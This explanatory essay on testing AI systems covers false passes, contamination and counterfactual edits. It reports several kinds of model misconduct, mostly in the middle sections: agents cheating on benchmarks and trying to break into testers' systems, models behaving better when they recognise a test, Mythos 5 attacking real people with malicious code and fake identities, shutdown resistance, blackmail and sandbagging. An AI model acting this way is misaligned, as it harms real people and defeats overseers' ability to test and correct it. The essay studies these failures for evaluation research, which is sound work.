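The physics problems had several other faults on the checklist. Two prompts didn't specify a convention, so the researchers accepted every convention the agents had chosen. Claude Opus 5.5 failed one problem because it kept reaching its output length limit, but it solved that problem in a separate run without web access. GLM 5.3 scored 21 with web access and 26 without, largely because a sign error early in a set of linked problems made later answers wrong too. Each agent attempted the full set only once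 under each condition, so a difference of this size is weak evidence about whether web access helps.

Even Astra's one remaining failure is debatable. No agent solved the problem, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. The intended solution relies on a loose reading of the prompt.

Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it. If an agent makes the same mistake as the answer key, the test counts its answer as correct and nobody has a reason to look again. A tester should therefore also recheck a random sample of passes.

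Tests of agents can contain such errors too, as Rabanser and colleagues found in τ-bench. They can go wrong in more ways because they also depend on simulated users, tools and permissions. A fault can invalidate a test as evidence for one claim but not for another. In the cybersecurity test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The run is no evidence that the model lacks hacking skills, because no amount of skill could have solved the task, but it is good evidence against a claim that the model never cheats.

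To count cheating attempts, AISI repeatedly revised its automatic monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that people had found by hand. The monitor could still miss some attempts, so AISI treats its counts as minimums.

Faulty tests can also make an agent look better than it is. peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a task from the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 that required making a program faster. The model did an unusual amount of the work outside the part that the test timed, and tailored its code to the test's data. An agent could get a high score this way without making the program much faster in ordinary use.

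### Passes that come from too little effort

A claim that a model cannot do something will pass any test that fails to bring out that ability. One setting can make a large difference. In the Apple study, DeepSeek-R1 failed Blocks World from four blocks upwards at temperature zero, but with ordinary random sampling its accuracy did not collapse until 30 blocks. In the physics study, Astra wrongly rejected two problems as impossible when it had no web access, but solved both when it had access.

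Before reporting that a model cannot do something, a tester should try different instructions, tools, settings and time limits until changes stop improving the result. The report should list what the tester tried, because someone else may think of something better. Chandra and colleagues expect that even the weakest agents in their study would do substantially better if a researcher read their work and asked for corrections. The agents' scores measure what they can do alone, so they probably understate what a physicist could do with an agent's help.

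More effort by the tester may not help if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of an AISI report, says models could sometimes sandbag when told to. AISI had no evidence at the time that they did it unprompted.

### Test items seen in training

A model may also pass because the test questions, or very similar ones, were in its training data, which is called contamination. Shojaee and colleagues noticed a possible sign of this in AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. People did better on the 2025 papers than on the 2024 papers, which suggests that the 2025 papers were easier, but models did worse on them. One explanation is that the models' training data included the older problems. This is weak evidence, because a problem that is easy for people may be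 hard for a model.

Using unpublished problems reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't remove it. Some of the physicists who contributed to *TheoPhysEval* had used AI tools while solving their problems, so Chandra and colleagues could not rule out a leak. The problems are now public, so a high score by a later model will be weaker evidence of its ability.

The agents had certainly memorised a great deal of physics, since most did about as well without web access as with it, even though many problems required detailed formulas from published papers. Whether this makes their success a false pass depends on the claim being tested. Knowing the formulas is a legitimate part of doing research calculations, but the same scores would be poor evidence that the agents could derive those formulas themselves.

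A practical remedy is to change a solved problem so that the old answer no longer works. Many of the physicists did this by adapting calculations from their recent papers. One problem moves a published calculation from five dimensions to four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and answered incorrectly. A test that reused the original problem could have given them credit for copying.

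### Models that recognise a test

A test of behaviour can also give a false pass if the model notices the test and behaves better than usual. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) describes a finding by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, that two models from other companies, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could also tell when they were being tested.

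A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. In its own audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tried to measure how often the model did act on it, using tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge model then scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of transcripts met that standard, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that the system card gives little or no information about whether these choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without this, a reader can't tell how much to discount a clean result.

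A small experiment by peralice suggests that the effect can be large. In a task with a tempting shortcut, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" at the start reduced that to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%.

peralice calls the work very tentative, and the line may also have hinted that shortcuts were unwelcome. Even so, Fable 5.2's low rate of cheating on such tests, about 10% on average, may partly reflect how obvious the tests are. On the flawed Terminal-Bench task, which nobody had designed as a trap, it cheated.

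### Realistic scenarios and their limits

One remedy is to make tests look more like real use. Souly and colleagues rebuilt the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside their simulation. They summarised real tasks that AISI staff had given to Claude Code, ran those tasks in the simulation, and asked models to pick out the simulated transcript from a pair. Most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

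The same simulation was less convincing when the task gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research. All the models then judged the simulated transcripts to be more test-like than real ones. Better tools and more natural messages can't hide that the task itself is suspicious.

Souly and colleagues argue that a model's suspicion that it is being tested need not ruin the test. If the model met an equally suspicious task in real use, it might also suspect a test and behave the same way. The argument is sound for such tasks, but it doesn't extend to ordinary work, where the model would have less reason for suspicion.

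Automated auditors such as Petri can go back and try another approach when the tested model says it suspects a test. In the final version of the conversation, the model may have no suspicion or may simply not mention it. Souly and colleagues therefore report separately how often suspicion appeared in the final version, in any version, and on average across versions.

### Comparing runs with and without recognition

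A tester can also sort finished runs by whether the model mentioned being tested and compare its behaviour in the two groups. This comparison can mislead, because the most extreme scenarios are likely to cause both more suspicion and more misbehaviour. A model may also suspect it is being tested without writing that down.

The comparison is even weaker when nearly every run includes the suspicion. At a rate of 96%, only about 12 of 300 runs would be free of it. If the model misbehaved in 20% of runs without the suspicion, there would be a 7% chance that all 12 showed no misbehaviour. Adding or removing a cue, as peralice did, avoids waiting for rare runs and keeps the task the same. But it shows the effect of that cue, which may differ from the effect of a suspicion the model forms for itself.

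When a model suspects it is being tested, a pass loses more value as evidence than a failure does, because a model that misbehaves while suspecting a test has still misbehaved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed a security incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people while often reasoning that they were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they recommend that testers treat such failures as important evidence.

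## Testing claims about why a model behaved as it did

To test a claim about why a model did something, the tester has to remove the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour stops. If Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people because it took them for simulated ones, clear evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't test the claim, because its answer may be wrong.

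### Removing the supposed cause

A counterfactual edit changes one feature of the input and leaves everything else unchanged. The tester runs the model many times on the original input and many times on the edited one, then compares how often the behaviour occurs with each.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. The model had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by a parameter named max, rounds the result down and adds a parameter named min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses.

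Perhaps Gemma was relying on the parameter names instead of working through the arithmetic. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The names "upper" and "lower" still triggered the mistake, so new names alone didn't prevent it. "Multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, so the names didn't have to be short for the change to work. The remaining explanation is that names suggesting a range misled the model.

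### How the comparison can mislead

An edit may change several things at once. In another case from the same study, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The investigation attributed the change to the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", because the story remained a comedy when the phrase was replaced with "I love being accepted". The new phrase removes the hint of addiction, but it is also more cheerful. A neutral wording, such as "I usually get accepted", would help show which difference mattered.

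Some behaviour is so unstable that almost any edit changes it. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose main character changed from Sarah to Anna after minor changes to the prompt. Someone who had tried only one of those changes might have concluded that it specifically affected names. A tester can guard against this mistake by also making a few edits that shouldn't matter. If those edits change how often the behaviour occurs as much as the edit under test does, the result doesn't support the explanation.

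The opposite mistake can occur when more than one cause is enough to produce the behaviour. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, placed AI agents in simulated companies, where some resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets. Either a threat to replace the agent or a conflict between its goal and the company's could alone trigger such behaviour. The invented rates below show why removing one circumstance at a time can be misleading.

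| | Goals conflict | Goals agree |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of replacement | 90% | 88% |
| No threat | 91% | 2% |

A tester who starts with both circumstances and removes only the threat will see the rate go from 90% to 91%, and may conclude that the threat had no influence. Removing only the conflict will make it seem that the conflict had no influence either. The tester needs to test all four combinations to see that either circumstance alone is enough to produce the behaviour.

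### CHIVE

Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of investigation in a system called CHIVE, which works in four steps:

1. It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags an unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator runs 5 to 15 counterfactual experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how much the rate of the behaviour changed.
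4. A separate judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

A full investigation costs about $1 to $2. The explanations are often compelling, but the researchers expect many to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause, so they treat only the measured effects of the edits as established.

The researchers turn these effects into claims that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard anything in between, which is sensible with only 30 responses on each side. If a behaviour occurs half the time, an edit that does nothing will appear to change the rate by more than 15 points in about a quarter of comparisons, and by 50 or more in about one in 7,000. For their evaluation, they also had judge models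 filter out confounded edits, unstable behaviour and cases without a coherent cause. Their main conclusions stayed the same without these filters.

CHIVE also made it possible to test whether interpretability tools, which examine a model's internals, help explain its behaviour. The three tools in the study all read activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about activations, natural-language autoencoders describe them in prose, and sparse autoencoders break them down into features with short labels. Given a transcript and a proposed edit, Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour, either without tools or with up to five uses of one tool.

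None of the tools improved its predictions or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 tried overnight to find better prompts and settings, but this made no difference. The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. Among the claims whose edits did change the behaviour, the prose descriptions explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases.

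Interpretability may still be useful for causal questions despite this result. The same kinds of tools helped auditors in earlier studies find hidden quirks that researchers had trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves obvious traces, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt. Their study also excluded tools that change a model's internal calculations, since using those would come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows how well any tool could have done, because some outcomes may be unpredictable without running the edit.

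The researchers' main caveat is that anyone who can make the edit doesn't need a tool to predict the result. Such tools would be most useful where no clean edit exists, such as when checking whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. The negative result is a reason to be cautious about the tools' output in those cases.

Training models on CHIVE's results to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour worked better. The models improved considerably, including on kinds of prompt that the training hadn't covered. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The comparison therefore gave no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its behaviour. Training models to give open-ended explanations had mixed results, and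 some explanations included confident but wrong predictions.

### Mythos 5 and the supposedly simulated targets

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in July 2026 that set models cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

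Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", which suggested it might have mistaken them for the simulated people that cybersecurity exercises often contain. An agent that attacked a real person by mistake would have a different fault from one that didn't care whether the person was real. In August, AISI said it could not yet be certain how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

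Järviniemi and colleagues tested the explanation by replaying the incident. When an agent's history becomes too long, software replaces it with a summary, and the agent works from that. The researchers made such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the results of its actions, so the model could not reach anyone. In separate runs, the researchers stopped the task and asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

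With about four edits, Mythos 5 started to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate didn't fall. Even with all 16 edits, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. They then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The claim that Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had been told the truth is false, at least from this point in the task. Telling it not to attack had a much larger effect than telling it the facts about the maintainer, although putting the instruction in its own prominent section may have contributed. It is less clear what Mythos 5 believed, because in some runs it kept reasoning that the maintainer was simulated despite being told otherwise.

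The answers to direct questions show that Mythos 5 could draw the right conclusion from the same summary, but not that it had done so while working, since a question about harm may prompt a model to consider something it would otherwise ignore. Depending on the model, 43% to 89% of attacks in the replays involved no written reasoning about harm to real people. The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in circumstances where they said that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

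Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", meaning that the goal of finishing the task influenced its conclusions. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments and counted how often the models used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding tool, although many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 used more invalid arguments than any other model, including less capable ones from the same developer, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

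The researchers also point out that every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the maintainer was real. Arguments that he or she was real could often rely on good evidence, while arguments that he or she was simulated had to rely on something else. A fairer test would include cases where the person really is simulated, to check whether the invalid arguments still favour the conclusion that the person is simulated.

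### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic also replayed the attack from various points for *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day as AISI's analysis. In some replays, Anthropic edited the model's own reasoning instead of a summary. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives the rates.

| Where the replay started | Without the edit | With the edit |
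|---|---|---|
| Early, before the attack | Began the attack in 83% of replays | Began it in 13% when its earlier reasoning noted possible harm to real people |
| In the middle or late in the attack | Stopped in 2% | Stopped in 5% when the transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers |

The late replays agree with AISI's result, since AISI also started after the model had settled on its plan. The early replays suggest that possible harm can influence Mythos 5 if it comes up early enough in the model's reasoning. But the early edit may have done more than supply a fact, because text in which the model appears to worry about harming people may also make it continue more cautiously, whatever it concludes about this target. Putting the same fact in a command's output instead would help separate the two effects.

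Anthropic had found similar behaviour in a September 2026 assessment of other incidents. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site while repeatedly describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic had at first reported that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It now said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

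The later assessment included counterfactual edits. Shortly before the model committed to the upload, Anthropic added technical signs that the site was real. The share of runs in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that the site might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model took unsanctioned actions in about 45% of runs with or without these signs. When Anthropic instead added an explicit statement that the site was live on the public internet, the model never continued with its original plan, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated site instead.

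That result seems to conflict with AISI's, in which even outright statements had no effect. However, the incidents differed, and so did the statement's position. Anthropic put its line in the output that the model had just received, while AISI's edits were part of a long summary of earlier work. Position also mattered in another of Anthropic's experiments, where a reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. If a statement doesn't change behaviour, the tester should therefore move it closer to the decision before concluding that the fact it states doesn't matter.

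Another of Anthropic's comparisons changed too much at once. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each command's output on its own, they judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic attributes the gap to bias from the context. But in that context, the testers had told the model it had no internet access, which was false but gave it a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. The copies also had to judge whether the outputs were real, while the original model could ignore the question. Some of the gap would probably have appeared even in an unbiased model.

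### Why newer models attacked less

To test whether other models would behave the same way, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and ran eight models on them. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and read the models' reasoning to see why they held back in the other runs.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
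|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same rate, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so it might attack more often in an easier setting. Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it might act differently if it thought they were real.

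Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in tests by both Anthropic and AISI. In Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident, the newer models began the attack 0% to 13% of the time. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

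Each explanation has some evidence. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This is a direct comparison, but it measured reasoning rather than attacks. AISI found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and that the newer Claude models did so much more often. That fits the idea that suspicion restrained the newer models, but it's a correlation, and the same training could have made them both more suspicious and better behaved.

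One way to separate the explanations would be to hint to Mythos 5 that it is in an alignment test, so that it shares the newer models' suspicion. If its attack rate fell from 60% to almost nothing, suspicion alone could account for the newer models' improvement. If it kept attacking, the newer models must differ in some other way. Removing the suspicion from a newer model would show more about how safe that model is, but is harder because a model can be suspicious without writing it down.

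The size of the improvement also depends on the scenario. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incident with the malicious package, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so in roughly 30%. Before taking those actions, they always stated that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result doesn't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one.

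### Did models resist being shut down?

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. Some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 without that instruction. Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation, but others disputed that interpretation.

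In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind proposed that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous. The models were told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which took priority. In its reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to treat the problems as its main goal and the shutdown as an obstacle. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting. The models also complied whenever the task was simply to shut themselves down, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to keep running.

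However, the clarified instruction removed the ambiguity and was also a firmer order. A model with a weak preference for staying on might ignore a polite request but obey a strict one, so its obedience doesn't prove that it had misunderstood the original instruction.

Palisade replied with a larger study, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Clearer and stronger instructions did reduce resistance, but some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of runs even when explicitly told not to. Ambiguity therefore can't explain the behaviour of every model. Resistance also increased when the prompt said that the model would never run again, as we would expect if the models were trying to preserve themselves. But the added sentence also makes the shutdown more dramatic, and the models were trained on many stories in which a machine refuses to be switched off, so they may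 have been imitating those stories. The results refute the claim that these models reliably allow a shutdown when told to, but they don't establish why the models resist.

The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects other cases in which alarming behaviour may have an ordinary cause. In one, AISI found Claude models refusing to help with safety research. Anthropic looked into similar refusals by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model may have mistaken the request for a jailbreak, an attempt to trick it into ignoring its safeguards. Researchers can test this in the same way, by making the request look less like a trick while keeping the research topic unchanged. If the model was only avoiding a jailbreak, it should refuse less often.

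### Removing a reason from the model's own reasoning

In the blackmail scenario by Lynch and colleagues, an AI agent that manages a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair, often after writing that they need to avoid being shut down. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such sentences cause the blackmail.

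Researchers cut off a model's reasoning just before a sentence about self-preservation and had the model continue from there many times. They compared how often it chose blackmail when the next sentence expressed the same idea and when it expressed a different one. The model could bring the idea up again a few lines later, which would make removing it seem to have little effect. So they also measured the effect of resampling repeatedly to keep the idea out of the later reasoning.

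Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Statements that set out a plan were harder to remove, because the model tended to return to them, but keeping them out had a large effect. Inserting sentences written by the researchers had smaller and less stable effects than choosing among continuations the model had produced itself, perhaps because a model doesn't readily follow reasoning it would not have produced. But in Anthropic's early replays of the Mythos 5 attack, an edit to the reasoning did have a large effect.

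*Thought Branches* removed the sentences the model wrote about being replaced but left in the emails announcing its replacement. The study is therefore good evidence against the claim that those sentences caused the blackmail, but it doesn't contradict the finding by Lynch and colleagues that a threat of replacement can be enough to trigger blackmail. The threat could influence the model without the model mentioning it, and testing that requires editing the emails.

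## What a pass or a failure supports, and for how long

A clean test result puts an upper limit on how often the system plausibly fails in situations like the ones tested. A valid failure disproves a claim that the system never fails in that way, but it may reveal little about how often it does. Either result applies to the version tested, and many users may have moved to a newer one by the time they read about it.

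### The upper limit after zero failures

Suppose the invented coding agent completes 300 independent runs and never deletes a file without consent. If its violation rate is *p*, its chance of completing *n* runs cleanly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 runs, the limit is 0.99%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

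If people use the agent a million times a day, a 1% violation rate means about 10,000 violations daily. The agent may commit none, but 300 clean runs can't rule out that many. The 1% limit assumes that the oracle catches every violation. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to about 2%.

A clean result can still be strong evidence about fairly common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the example of AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. By Kaur's formula, that result is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails on 0.5% of requests as from one that fails on 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%. AdvBench could therefore help show that a developer had halved a 1% failure rate, but not a 0.1% one.

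Kaur also calculates that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 requests, so even one failure would favour the lower rate of 0.5%.

### Repeating the same prompts

The 1% limit requires 300 independent runs, but testers often run a few prompts many times. If an agent handles a prompt safely once, it will probably do so again, so a repeat adds less information than a new prompt. The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how alike the repeats are. When ρ is 0, repeats of one prompt are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and when it is 1, every repeat of a prompt gives the same result.

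With *m* runs of each prompt, a standard correction divides the number of runs by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

If 30 prompts are run 10 times each and results from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 runs then give about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 5%.

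This is an approximation. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own failure rate. For the same correlation, that model gives a limit of about 3.4%. If all repeats of a prompt gave the same result, the 300 runs would provide only as much information as 30, and the limit would be 9.5%.

A tester who saw no failures has to assume a correlation, because identical results contain no variation to measure. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, gave AI agents the same questions repeatedly, usually 64 times, and measured correlations from 0.30 to 0.77. This makes 0.5 a reasonable assumption, but they measured whether answers were right, and rare violations may cluster differently. Reporting the limit for several correlations is therefore safer.

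To estimate an overall rate, it is usually better to run new prompts than to repeat the same ones. By Mustahsan and colleagues' formula, spreading 400 runs over 100 tasks instead of 10 would cut the standard error by about 65% if the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5. Repeats are more useful for finding which prompts are risky. In a refusal test of Llama 3.1 8B, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single run disagreed with the majority result from 20 runs for about 7.5% of prompts. Using three runs reduced this to about 5%.

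A report also has to state whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses for four of 328 prompts. The developer had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card didn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that lead to harmful responses, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which matters more to users.

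### Conditions outside the sample

The test's 1% upper limit applies only to the mix of situations the tester sampled. Suppose the system's bin worked in all 300 runs but fails in 2% of real use. If the agent deletes a file every time the bin fails, its overall violation rate could be almost 3%.

Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real messages. Passing these benchmarks is therefore poor evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use. It may be better evidence of how a model handles deliberate attacks, which the benchmarks imitate, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

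*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives a good example of careful wording. In a test of an automated evaluator, none of 20 components set off a false alarm, which put the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 13.9%. The paper says that this bound applies under its own sampling frame and guarantees nothing about other classes of component. However, its label for the result, "SAFETY CONFIRMED", could easily mislead readers who don't know that the researchers had chosen to tolerate a rate of up to 20%.

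### What a search supports

If a guided search finds a deletion on its 4,000th attempt, the claim that deletions never happen is false. But this doesn't mean the violation rate is 1 in 4,000, because the search doesn't sample ordinary use. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss others if it covers the wrong cases.

The tester can still measure how often the agent fails in the case that the search found. This takes fresh runs, because chance failures in the earlier runs may be part of why the tester kept the case. If, for example, 24 of 100 fresh runs end in a deletion, the failure rate in that case is probably between 16% and 34%. To estimate how often this failure happens in real use, the tester also needs to know how often users meet the same conditions.

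The rule of three applies to 300 independent runs, but not to a search in which each prompt depends on the last reply. Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 prompts this way has made one attempt, not 100. If the search finds no failures, applying the rule would wrongly put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3%.

The value of a failed search depends on how well the search separates faulty systems from sound ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so finding nothing is nine times as likely with an acceptable model. If the search also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing would be only 1.5 times as likely and therefore weak evidence. Testers can roughly estimate the success rate against unsafe models by planting faults.

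### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Jones and colleagues use a forecasting method that extracts more information from a test that found no failures by extrapolating from the riskiest requests. They mostly calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, which let them measure probabilities far too small to observe by sampling.

Suppose a tester estimates the chance of a harmful answer for each of 1,000 requests. The riskiest request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one, and the tenth-riskiest has a 1 in 100 million chance. The tenth-riskiest of 1,000 is roughly as risky as the riskiest of 100, so testing ten times as many requests has raised the highest risk from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, halving the exponent. Extending the straight line that Jones and colleagues fit to the risk scores means assuming that each further tenfold increase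 will halve the exponent again.

| Number of requests | Chance of the harmful answer on the riskiest request (invented) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 (forecast) |

The real method uses ten scores rather than two, but an unusual test set can still change the forecast a lot. Across all their test sizes, Jones and colleagues' forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve was too low in 72%. In a more realistic experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly forecast whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

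The researchers checked forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, using requests written by a language model. They suggest the method should extend to billions of requests, but they could not check this.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) found a more serious problem when it applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic. For all 11 models tested, the forecasts underestimated the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The paper shows that the method can fail badly when the test set lacks a rare kind of input that occurs in real use. If one request in 50,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 requests has only a 2% chance of including one, and the ten highest scores will probably not reveal the danger.

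The same paper tried training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. In two small artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead estimates the probability of failure for individual requests, and suggests that these estimates could be used in Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

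### How long published findings last

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they measured the effect in the newer models relative to the effect in the original paper and fitted a trend line by release date. They called a finding expired if the line had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less by 30 September 2026.

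| Verdict | Share of findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 44% | Inventing citations, miscounting letters, abandoning a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 34% | Susceptibility to jailbreaks, judge models' preference for longer answers |
| Persisted | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 6% | Judge models' preference for their own outputs, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven choice of "random" numbers |

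In the best-known example, a 2023 study found that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented citations. Some other models still do, and a finding labelled "expired" may hold strongly for a particular model, because the label describes the trend across all 20 models.

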